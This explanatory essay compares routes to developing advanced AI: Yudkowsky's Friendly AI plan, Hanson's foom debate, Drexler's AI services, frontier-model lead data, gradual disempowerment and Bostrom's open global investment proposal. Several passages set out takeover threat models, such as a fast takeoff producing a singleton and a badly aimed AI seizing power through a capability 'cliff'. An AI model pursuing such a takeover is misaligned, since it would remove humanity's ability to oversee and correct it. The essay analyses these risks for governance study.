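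Yudkowsky acknowledged that perhaps only a fifth of humanity would turn out to care about kindness and the other four-fifths would vote to exclude them. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he regarded that as taking over the world, and he guessed that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. His safeguards also give outsiders no easy way to check that the programmers are running CEV and not something that favours themselves. The scheme protects humanity from the programmers' opinions only if the programmers keep their word, and they would choose the Last Judge as well.

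### Would a large institution do worse?

A self-improving AI could pull ahead, and its goals could decide everything, no matter who built it. The case against companies and governments therefore rests entirely on the claim that profit and military aims crowd out care. Without that claim, the argument shows only that the first developer should be careful, and a careful company would meet that requirement.

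Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt that companies would be careful enough. A nonprofit could add safeguards long before they were needed, and could spend most of its effort on the last few per cent of their performance. Researchers at a company might not get the time or money to do the same. Their managers might not even want a very scrupulous machine, such as a data-mining program that argued with the chief executive about layoffs. For a company that seriously expected to build AI more intelligent than people, he recommended a less demanding standard. It should build each structural safeguard one stage before the AI needed it, and teach the AI the 10% of moral content that provided 90% of the benefit. He evidently expected companies to take some precautions, though fewer than a nonprofit would.

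Other parts of the same paper weaken the claim. Yudkowsky predicted that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as building the rest of it. If he was right, skipping this work would save little time, and competition would give companies hardly any reason to do so. He worried more that builders wouldn't understand the problem. In 2004 he named well-meaning young university researchers with venture capital as a more pressing danger than terrorists. A nonprofit can misunderstand the problem too, so this worry is not really an argument about institutions.

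He did describe one situation in which rivalry would be deadly. With enough computing power, a project could search blindly for designs that worked, as evolution does, without understanding them. Making the AI Friendly would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and whoever cheated by neglecting that work would win. He thought humanity might survive ten such leading projects, but not a hundred. Current training is closer to this than to the hand-built minds he imagined in 2001. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until a language model's outputs score well, and engineers don't write the model's goals line by line. His claim that rivalry would crowd out work on Friendliness may therefore be more plausible now than when he made it.

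Military aims need a separate counterargument, because a defence ministry has no customers and could in principle take its time. The simplest is that a weapon serves one side, so a superintelligence built to defeat an enemy isn't Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, however carefully the ministry builds it. This objection doesn't apply to all government projects, since a government could build AI for other reasons.

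In 2001, Yudkowsky's main complaint about governments was that they would regulate AI badly. He thought a review board could help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that the board would force its mistakes on all the others. He preferred to trust that the brightest researchers would have the most advanced projects, which made sense if talent decided who was ahead. If money mattered more, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers understood and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.

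### Could a small team go unnoticed?

A group capable of building superintelligence first might not be allowed to finish. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that the size of the successful project would depend on the route it took. Some routes, such as scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer, would need many kinds of experts and a lot of equipment. AI might not, because thousands of researchers could supply most of the ideas over several decades before a small team or even one person found the last one needed.

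Bostrom thinks a government would probably nationalise any project on its territory that it believed was close to takeoff. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through theft, bribery, threats or force. This would be a disaster for the Friendly AI plan, because the careful group would have done the difficult work for the kind of institution it had hoped to pre-empt.

It is less clear whether states would notice in time. An intelligence agency could track the most capable researchers, but it would also have to recognise which of many projects would succeed, and the experts who might advise it disagree about that. A team that needed only ideas and ordinary computers would be very hard to spot. In a fast takeoff, there might be little to see until it was too late to act.

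The Singularity Institute would have found it hard to hide, however. It published its intentions online, asked the public for donations, and wanted to teach other projects about safety. A group has to be visible to attract talent and money, and the better it argues that its work could decide the future of the world, the more reason it gives a government to step in. A group can become more secretive later. MIRI partly did so in 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, but by then everyone who followed the field knew about it.

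### Openness instead of secrecy

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-founded the open-source project OpenCog in 2008, shares the hope for a friendly outcome but thinks openness is the better way to get it. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubt that any method will guarantee that advanced AI is good for humans, but they think developers can still make a Friendly system much more likely than not. They therefore see options besides holding AI back and developing it recklessly.

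Most of their nine suggestions resemble advice on raising a child more than a proof. They include giving the AI plenty of ethical instruction suited to its stage of development, keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, and involving people closely throughout. They also include encouraging people with very different views to look for consensus, and building a community of AIs that support one another. An open project seems well suited to this, because outsiders can inspect the code, point out mistakes and add moral perspectives that a small team lacks. Openness also partly addresses the problem that CEV leaves unsolved, because nobody has to take the programmers' word for what they are building.

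Openness also carries a risk, because a careless group can copy the code, remove the safeguards and carry on. How much that matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI develops gradually, the large open community will probably stay ahead of the careless group, and having many people teach the AI is better than having a few. If one unfinished program can suddenly become a superintelligence, publishing it gives everyone a dangerous program before anyone knows how to make it safe. Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree about secrecy largely because they disagree about how suddenly AI will advance.

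Goertzel and Pitt recommend developing AGI sooner rather than later, partly because the same ideas would develop faster on the more powerful computers of the future, leaving less time for care. Yudkowsky made a surprisingly similar argument in 2001, saying that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI but not a Friendly one, so each year of waiting allows less capable people to build AI. He also hoped that projects would share their safety findings openly, whatever they did with the rest of their work.

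### The field these writers were addressing

Two surveys described AGI research before the present boom. Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) found 45 active projects. Most were in companies or universities, most published open-source code, and few had military connections. The three largest were DeepMind (owned by Google), the Human Brain Project (an academic project based in Switzerland) and OpenAI (then a nonprofit). McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 active projects, again mainly in companies and universities.

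Baum also recorded the projects' stated goals. Most were what he called humanitarian (benefiting humanity as a whole) or intellectualist (advancing knowledge). Most projects were not active on safety, but a cluster of corporate projects with humanitarian goals did work on it, while a cluster of academic projects with intellectualist goals did not. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the crowding-out claim, since the projects without a profit motive were often the ones neglecting safety.

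The evidence is thin, because a goal is easy to state and a company has good commercial reasons to say that it wants to benefit humanity. Baum's survey relied on published information, so it would have missed a hidden project of the kind Bostrom imagined. Still, the surveys suggest that the Friendly AI plan was not absurd, since most of the projects they found were small or medium-sized, and a well-funded nonprofit could be among the three largest.

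### The price of being first

Those conditions no longer hold. Yudkowsky mentioned a hundred million dollars as a large but obtainable sum, and OpenAI has committed about 500 times that, or $50 billion, to computing in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI's budget also pays for experiments and for serving its customers, but single training runs have become very expensive too. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. A charity could not pay for that out of ordinary donations, and it couldn't easily hide a project that needed tens of thousands of specialised chips.

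Better algorithms would reduce the computing power a small project needs, but the leader would benefit from them too. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a team with a five-hundredth of the leader's computing power would need nine halvings, or six years, to match what the leader can do today, and by then the leader will have advanced further. Improvements that everyone shares also make AI cheaper for careless developers to build. To catch up, a small team would have to find a very large improvement that nobody else had and keep it secret. This is possible, and it is roughly what Bostrom had in mind, but a project couldn't count on it.

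Governments could instead lend researchers the hardware. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly equivalent to the H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 320 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. Public machines on this scale are very useful for studying AI systems and testing safety methods, but they won't let a university overtake the leading AI companies. A state that paid for a machine hundreds of times larger would surely want a say in what the researchers built with it, and the project would no longer be independent.

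The most promising reply is that a small group doesn't have to build the AI if it can influence whoever does. Yudkowsky planned for this from the start. He wanted to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" who would not work on the institute's own project and so could sign other projects' confidentiality agreements and help them with safety. Safety research can cost far less than a frontier model, so rising costs have hurt this part of the plan much less than the rest.

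Influence can have unintended effects, though. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If so, warnings about the AI race helped two of the leading competitors to enter it. Some people who shared Yudkowsky's concerns had also doubted the institute's approach. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often called MIRI's strategy bad, though he admitted that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Amodei's company, Anthropic, now tries to influence the course of AI by building frontier systems.

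Yudkowsky has since given up on being first. In 2001 he dismissed relinquishing AI as practically impossible, because "we" could no more agree to do that than to end world hunger. In a 2023 Time article, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

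## The case that AI spread across many institutions produces no singleton

The plan for a small Friendly AI project depends on one AI pulling far ahead of everyone else. Robin Hanson disputed this premise with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in capability. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

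Hanson expects growth to speed up. In a later summary of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years and may come to double every few months or faster. That would transform the world, but he expects the growth to be spread across the whole economy. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about speed as well, but the word "local" in Yudkowsky's definition matters more to anyone choosing a route.

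### Why a head start leaks away

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses each generation of its tools to build a better one. It keeps its main improvements secret and stays closed until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. A sensible investor would want a lot of evidence before believing this plan would work, and Hanson thought claims for an AI project with the same plan needed just as much.

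The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

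Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads tend to be larger when resources are very unequal, when winning once helps a competitor win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They tend to be smaller when competitors buy from one another, copy one another, follow common standards, or own shares in one another.

Adding competitors narrows the leader's margin over its nearest rival but widens its lead over the average project. Suppose each project's result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. With two projects, the winner beats the runner-up by 33 points on average and scores 17 above the average result. With nine, it beats the runner-up by only 10 points but scores 40 above the average.

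Much of the debate was about whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought they could not, because the designs of the time were so different. Two AIs might each have a concept of an apple, but they would in effect have written it in different languages, so a new project would find it easier to learn everything again. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then converge, as engineers find out what works, standards spread, and those who keep unusual designs fall behind.

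Hanson has done better on this point. Nearly all leading language models use a version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and developers can train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. He did less well when he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, since current training looks rather like that. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humans already know, which fairly describes training on much of the internet.

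### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not be a single system. He observes that most studies of the subject imagine a mind that pursues goals, like an idealised human decision-maker. He looks instead at how people produce AI systems and what they use them for.

Drexler set out the argument in a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019). AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks. Because AI systems perform tasks, developers can use them to automate this work bit by bit, and each gain speeds up the rest. The process leads to what he calls comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that can together do any task, including creating new services. The collection has the generality of an AGI even if no single system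 in it does.

*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A drug company might use one service to read the scientific literature, another to propose molecules, another to predict which are toxic and another to check the others' work for mistakes. Each could be far better than any chemist at its own job, but it would stop once it had delivered its result, and it wouldn't need a plan for the world to do that job.

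Drexler's account includes agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions on their own. The encyclopedia entry *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him as calling them "a class of service-providing products", but he doesn't think progress depends on them. He also accepts that AI could speed up its own development enormously. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, according to a summary of Shah (2019), AI services could together produce an intelligence explosion before anyone builds a single general agent.

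One objection is that customers may want agents anyway. Somebody who wants to be rich would pay a great deal for a system he could tell to earn money, and AI companies already sell agents for less ambitious jobs. A more serious objection here is that Drexler gives a good reason to doubt that a single machine will take over, but not that a single company will. One company could still own all the best services, including those that create new ones, and it would then look very much like UberTool.

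AI might also weaken the forces that keep knowledge spread out. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered across the economy. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) points out that powerful AI could write down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and could process much more information at once. If so, it may become efficient for fewer people to control more. Hanson's argument relies on know-how being hard to gather in one place, and AI may be unusually good at gathering it.

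### What this means for the choice of route

If Hanson is right, a large commercial institution is safe because of its dealings with others, whatever its motives. It rents computers, hires people who later leave, and has to sell products that rivals can study. A secret state programme has few such dealings, so it is more like UberTool. By Hanson's conditions, a state that published its results would be less likely to gain a runaway lead than a company that published nothing. By the same conditions, the secrecy of today's frontier laboratories makes such a lead more likely.

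Hanson also thought that planning for a singleton could do harm even if nobody could create one. If a group announces that its AI will take over the world, other people may reasonably treat this as a declaration of total war, in which neither side can safely cooperate. The belief that the winner will take everything can then become self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky objected that he had never attacked anyone, and that a winner might choose to leave everyone alone. Hanson conceded that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he shared Yudkowsky's assumptions about AI.

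The drawback of spreading AI across many institutions is that nobody can impose friendly goals on all of it. A careful company can decide what its own systems do, but it can't stop a careless one. Yudkowsky found this future abhorrent, for much the same reasons that had led him to the Sysop Scenario. If no AI could improve quickly enough to take over, he would try for a constitutional system controlled by majority vote. That would also be a singleton, but one people reached by agreement. Hanson didn't rule out wanting a singleton if people could choose the kind, but he worried about the fight it might take to get one.

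### How fast takeoff changes the argument

Yudkowsky thought economic history was a poor guide because farmers, scribes and physicists have all had the same kind of brain, even as writing and science helped people think. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the inventor as well as the inventions. He therefore expected a threshold, like that of a nuclear chain reaction. Hanson replied that this theory was new and untested, and that being able to rewrite one's own mind doesn't bring the wisdom to do it well.

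In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the speed of takeoff, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows, as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Humans supply most of the effort at first, until a point Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the system supplies most of it.

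Suppose that after the crossover the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, *I*. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance is constant, *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*, which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion as *I* rises, *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the formula gives infinitely many within two years, though physical limits would intervene.
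- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*², because the easy improvements run out, growth slows down even though the system is getting smarter.

Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, but Bostrom's main reply to Hanson's picture of shared growth depends only on how the length of takeoff compares with the usual gap between rivals. In past technology races, the runner-up has often arrived a few months or years later. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its first satellite just under four months afterwards. A takeoff of days or weeks would be over well within such a gap. Hanson agreed that this was the central issue, but found it hard to accept that takeoff would be so much shorter than one team's usual lead over another, or than the time others need to react.

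The effect of speed is easy to calculate in a simple case. If two projects follow the same path, with capability doubling every *D* months, and one is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2 to the power *L*/*D* times as capable as its rival. "Capability" here must be something that can sensibly be doubled, such as the amount of research a project can do in a day.

| Doubling time | One-week lead | One-month lead | Two-month lead |
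|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.04 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| One month | 1.2 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| One week | 2 times | 20 times | About 400 times |

With a doubling time of four months, two rivals who are two months behind can together do more research than the leader. With a doubling time of one week, it would take about 400 such rivals. Leaks would also matter much more, because if rivals could copy everything the leader knew a week ago, its advantage in the bottom row would fall from 400 times to 2. But people take weeks to change jobs and read papers, so leaks that are quick enough today might be far too slow then. These sums leave out the possibility that a leader might use its better AI to double faster than its rivals, which would widen the gap, or might have to wait for chips like everyone else.

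Yudkowsky thought one project might take over even if all projects shared their discoveries perfectly. He described nanotechnology as a steep technological landscape, where a project that keeps its discoveries to itself can pull ahead and dominate, but sharing prevents this. He thought AI probably had cliffs, where a single further discovery gives one project the option of taking over, however much it had shared until then. A machine with bad goals would take that option, because it would gain far more from seizing everything than from trade. Hanson accepted that a machine that saw itself in a total war would fight, but said he was still waiting for a good argument that the cliffs existed.

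### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for as long as 100 days. Seventeen models took the top position between that release and June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks. If capability doubles every four months, a model with a seven-week lead is only 1.3 times as capable as the one behind it.

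The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which makes the contest sound more even than it was, because OpenAI often overtook its own earlier models. On the scores that Epoch AI lists, OpenAI's models led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

Even so, others were close behind. In late May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had set twelve weeks earlier. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's best model at the time, which was less than seven weeks old. Epoch AI cautions that some of the differences between the top models are within the margin of error.

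Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a good test of how fast capability spreads beyond the richest laboratories. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in an October 2025 study. The average gap in score was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the lag in months probably depends a good deal on how it is measured.

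On the whole, these figures favour Hanson. They would favour Yudkowsky if the leader's margin kept growing while its rivals had similar resources, or if open models fell steadily further behind. An increase from three months to four is too small to show either trend. But the figures leave out unreleased models, where a laboratory following UberTool's plan would have its lead. Yudkowsky would also expect close competition until someone reached the threshold he predicted. Leads this short would be stronger evidence for Hanson if they persisted after AI systems had taken over most of the research.

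### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI has already contributed to its own development. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training the company's Gemini models. The faster method cut their training time by only 1%.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to be careful with a company's own estimate of how much its AI speeds up its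 research.

The Epoch AI scores offer a more recent but indirect test. The top score rose by 3.4 points between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, then by 10.8 points in the six and a half months to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The second rate is nearly three times the first, which is roughly what one would expect if AI had begun to speed up research.

There are other explanations. Each score is uncertain by several points, and no model had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro when the series ended in June. Spending on computing also rose steeply, which could have produced faster progress without any help from AI. Progress that outpaced growth in both computing power and research staff would be better evidence of feedback.

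Even if AI greatly sped up AI research, that wouldn't settle the debate over whether a singleton would emerge. Drexler predicts that AI will automate AI research, and Hanson expects growth to speed up enormously. Both views could fit a future in which several laboratories accelerated together, with open models a few months behind. Yudkowsky's view requires the gains to stay inside the laboratory that makes them, so that its faster research and its growing lead reinforce each other.

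### Drift without a singleton

A world with no singleton could still go badly. Suppose a bank lets an AI approve its loans because a rival cut costs by doing so. Its auditors then need AI to check the decisions, and so do the regulators who check the auditors. After twenty years there may be nobody who can explain why a town can't get credit, or who has the authority to change that. This would happen without any machine seizing power, because each institution gave up a little human judgement whenever keeping it was too expensive.

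Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. Institutions that can do without people may gradually stop serving them, and any single institution that keeps relying on people loses ground to its competitors. A Friendly AI in one company would do little to prevent this.

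*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that many groups might gain the means to make biological weapons or launch serious cyberattacks, and that someone might always be attempting a takeover. It still suggests that a world of many powers could be the lesser evil. A single organisation in control might fix the wrong values permanently, attract ruthless people to its top jobs, and tempt rival states to attack before it was ready. The post also suggests that personal AIs could make cooperation easier without a central authority. They could find and negotiate mutually beneficial deals, and let the other side inspect their code to check that they would keep a promise.

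The more traditional reply is that law and trade have restrained powerful organisations before, without anyone controlling the whole world. A company that mistreats its customers can lose them to a competitor, and governments can regulate it or break it up. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India, but the British Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. The American government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974 and broke it up in 1984.

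But these remedies were slow, and the East India Company did enormous damage first. A capability that doubled every four months would have doubled 27 times between the start of the AT&T case and the break-up. Courts and regulators could use AI to work faster, which would help if they could get systems as good as those of the companies they regulate. They would also need governments that still had reason to care about ordinary people, and a government would have less reason to if it no longer depended on its citizens' work or taxes.

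## The case for leaving development to companies

Companies already build nearly all frontier AI, so leaving the work to them requires no new institution. Supporters of this approach still need to show that companies would do the work better than whoever might replace them.

One advantage is that customers and investors, who can stop paying, fund the big technology companies' enormous capital spending. A government would have to find a similar sum in its budget every year. Companies also have a reason to offer their models widely, because they earn more by selling to more people. A clinic in Nairobi and a bookkeeper in Ohio can rent the same model, whereas a defence ministry that built it would have good reasons to keep it to itself.

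Companies are also weaker than the states they operate in, and they have no army or police. Customers, employees and competitors can take them to court, and legislators can tax them, regulate them or break them up. Someone with a complaint against a secret state project has to rely on other parts of the same state.

A government can closely supervise a company it doesn't own. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) points out that private firms such as Lockheed Martin make most of America's advanced weapons. The government typically owns no part of these firms, but it is their main customer, stations officials in their factories and can order them to put its contracts first. In the comments on the paper, he adds that a dangerous system would have to get past two vetoes, the company's and the government's, while a state project has only one. If each independently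 caught a given danger half the time, both would miss it only a quarter of the time. Their decisions probably wouldn't be independent, though, since fear of a foreign rival could sway both.

### A company anyone can buy into

Bostrom's paper contains the most detailed plan for leaving development to companies. He calls the plan "basically the status quo", or more precisely something the status quo partly resembles. He says he doesn't hold it with great conviction, but wants it available for comparison with more radical proposals.

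In the fullest version of this proposal, one publicly traded American company would lead the development of AGI. Anyone in the world could buy its shares, including the citizens and governments of rival powers, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would ideally own a significant part. The board would meet more often than most boards and have its own resources to check what the company was doing.

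The company would obey the laws of its home country. The American government could ban a product, vet technical staff to prevent spying, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain safety standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. It might also help the company get ahead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips, and letting it buy those competitors.

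Bostrom also describes a version with several companies and none of this favouritism, which would look more like the present. He doesn't choose between the two versions. A single company could pause without a rival overtaking it, while having several would lower prices for customers and leave each company with less power.

The gains would spread through dividends, taxes and cheaper services. Pension funds, charities and governments could hold shares for people too poor to buy any. Foreign governments could vote their shares and regulate what the company sold in their own countries. Bostrom hopes wealthy and powerful people everywhere would then have a personal reason to protect the company, and rival states would have a little less reason to race against or sabotage it.

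### Who gets the money and who gets the votes

Owning part of a company doesn't necessarily bring a matching say in how it is run. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares with equal rights to profit but different voting rights, for example one vote per class A share, ten per class B share and 1,000 per class C share. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be limited to citizens of countries that agree to rules on responsible AI, and key people such as founders could receive class C shares.

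Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founders hold 100 class B shares, and everyone else holds class A. The company makes a profit of $100 billion, pays 20% of it to its home government in tax and distributes the rest.

| Holder | Shares | Dividends | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 100 | $8 billion | 1,000 | 52.6% |
| Investors at home | 400 | $32 billion | 400 | 21.1% |
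| Foreign citizens and pension funds | 300 | $24 billion | 300 | 15.8% |
| Foreign governments | 150 | $12 billion | 150 | 7.9% |
| Charities | 50 | $4 billion | 50 | 2.6% |

The founders get a tenth of the dividends and win every majority vote. The home government owns no shares, but it collects $20 billion in tax, as much as the founders and the foreign governments receive combined.

If a group's shares carry *k* votes each and all the others carry one, the group has a majority of the votes once it owns more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the company. That is about 9.1% with ten votes per share, and with class C's 1,000 votes, one share in a thousand would be enough. Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrations and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but shares with extra votes could easily undermine that aim.

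They could also serve it. If the foreign governments in the example signed a safety agreement and exchanged their shares for class B, they would have 1,500 of the 3,250 votes, or 46%. The founders' portion of the votes would fall to 31%, and nobody's dividends would change. But if one country owned all 150 of those shares, it would have nearly half the votes without exceeding a 20% limit on shares, so the limit would have to cover votes too.

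Bostrom argues that even an unequal shareholding would be fairer to the world than an American national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. When a fraction *p* of people own everything equally and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of humanity, so a project that belonged equally to all of them and to nobody else would have a coefficient of about 0.96.

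Open investment would leave fewer people with nothing than that national project would, but it would give more to those at the very top. In the national project, no 1% of humanity would own more than 24% of the total (1 divided by 4.2). Bostrom reports that the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and he thinks share ownership is even more concentrated. His estimate also assumes that people would own AI companies in roughly the same proportions as they own other companies, which is unlikely given the stakes held by founders and early investors.

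### Making seizure expensive

Foreigners will buy shares only if they expect to keep them. Bostrom borrows several ideas from oil and mining companies that work in countries with unreliable governments. The AI company could spread its data centres over several countries and keep some patents and trained models abroad. A government that seized the headquarters would then fail to get much of what it wanted.

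His most unusual suggestion is a remote switch. Nine countries would each hold a secret key and use it to send a signed message to the company's American data centres every day. The centres would run only if at least four messages arrived. If six countries stopped sending them, the centres would shut down until the United States honoured its promises to shareholders. The American government seems very unlikely to allow this, and its engineers might be able to remove the switch once they controlled the building.

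Ordinary property law may be more useful than international agreements because, as Bostrom argues in the August 2025 version of the paper, it binds the United States more tightly. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, which leaves the other side with no remedy in American courts. Less formal agreements are weaker still. Britain helped to develop the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised continued cooperation, but the McMahon Act of 1946 cut it off from the technology. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, by contrast, requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

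Bostrom gives some exceptions. During the Great Depression, the US government cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. Emergency laws have also allowed the government to freeze or seize foreign-owned assets. Compensation can also come very late. The American army took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, and the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980. In a fast takeoff, even a ruling within a year might come too late.

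### How it compares with the alternatives

Bostrom compares his model with three others, each named after an earlier project. The Manhattan Project built the American atomic bomb. CERN is a European physics laboratory that many states run together. Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a satellite network, with votes roughly in proportion to each member's investment and use. He asks how widely each model would spread benefits and power, who would pay, how soon it could start, whether today's companies and rival states would accept it, and how well it could keep secrets.

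| Alternative | Bostrom's main objections | What he grants it |
|---|---|---|
| National project | Excludes foreigners, needs vast public funding, puts power in the hands of the security services | Could develop AI very fast |
| International laboratory | Slow to set up, expensive for governments, very hard to protect from spies | Potentially fairer between countries and more acceptable to some great powers |
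| Consortium of governments | Needs a treaty and public money, has no private owners to resist a seizure | May seem more legitimate, and could spare other countries American tax on their profits |

He mentions proposals for a nonprofit developer only in passing and gives charities a role as shareholders instead. This leaves a gap. A nonprofit would struggle to raise the money, but it wouldn't have a company's duty to investors, so it might find it easier to turn down a profitable but dangerous product.

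None of the models would by itself stop anyone else from building AGI. Bostrom accepts that rival states that owned shares might still start their own projects, because the United States could refuse to sell them its best systems. He also accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence and that listing on a stock exchange could force a company to reveal useful information to its competitors. In a fast takeoff, regulators would be too slow, so officials might have to work inside the company. Investors would then want further protection. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

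In *Open Global Investment*, Algon (2025) compares the same models on more criteria, filling in many of the ratings without guidance from Bostrom. The company model would take months to set up and the others years. But it gets only a medium rating for enforcing safety standards inside the project, while all three public models get medium-high. These ratings are rough guesses, but if the main danger is a system nobody can control, safety should count for more than most of the other criteria.

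Bostrom says that an AI seizing power on its own initiative is a problem for every model of AI development. A member of MIRI's technical governance team objected that a worldwide halt would prevent this, since nobody would build such an AI. Bostrom thinks developers are more likely to succeed in giving AI the right goals than governments are to shut down its development. He offers the company model as a way to develop AGI, not as an argument for developing it.

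### Thierer's case against government control

Bostrom is relaxed about close ties between the company and the state, but Adam Thierer considers them the main danger. The R Street Institute published his essay, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders had called for the government to own half of the largest AI companies. Officials in the Trump administration had also reportedly discussed public stakes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer opposes small stakes as well as outright ownership because both give politicians a way to direct the technology.

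Thierer's economic argument is that nobody knows in advance which designs and businesses will work. People find out by trying many of them in the market, where most fail. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which firms and designs deserved support, and companies would then put more effort into pleasing officials and less into their products. Thierer also believes that private investment and experiment made America the leader in technology, and that the country would lose this strength by copying China's more centralised approach.

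He illustrates the danger of favouritism with the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that regulators responsible for an industry's performance tend to end up protecting its existing companies. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn decided the board was beyond reform and helped abolish it.

Thierer's last argument is about free speech. People increasingly use AI to find information and form opinions, so a government with a stake in an AI company could influence what they read. The Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and Thierer fears that officials could use the same kind of power over a chatbot's answers. He would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and generally applicable rules.

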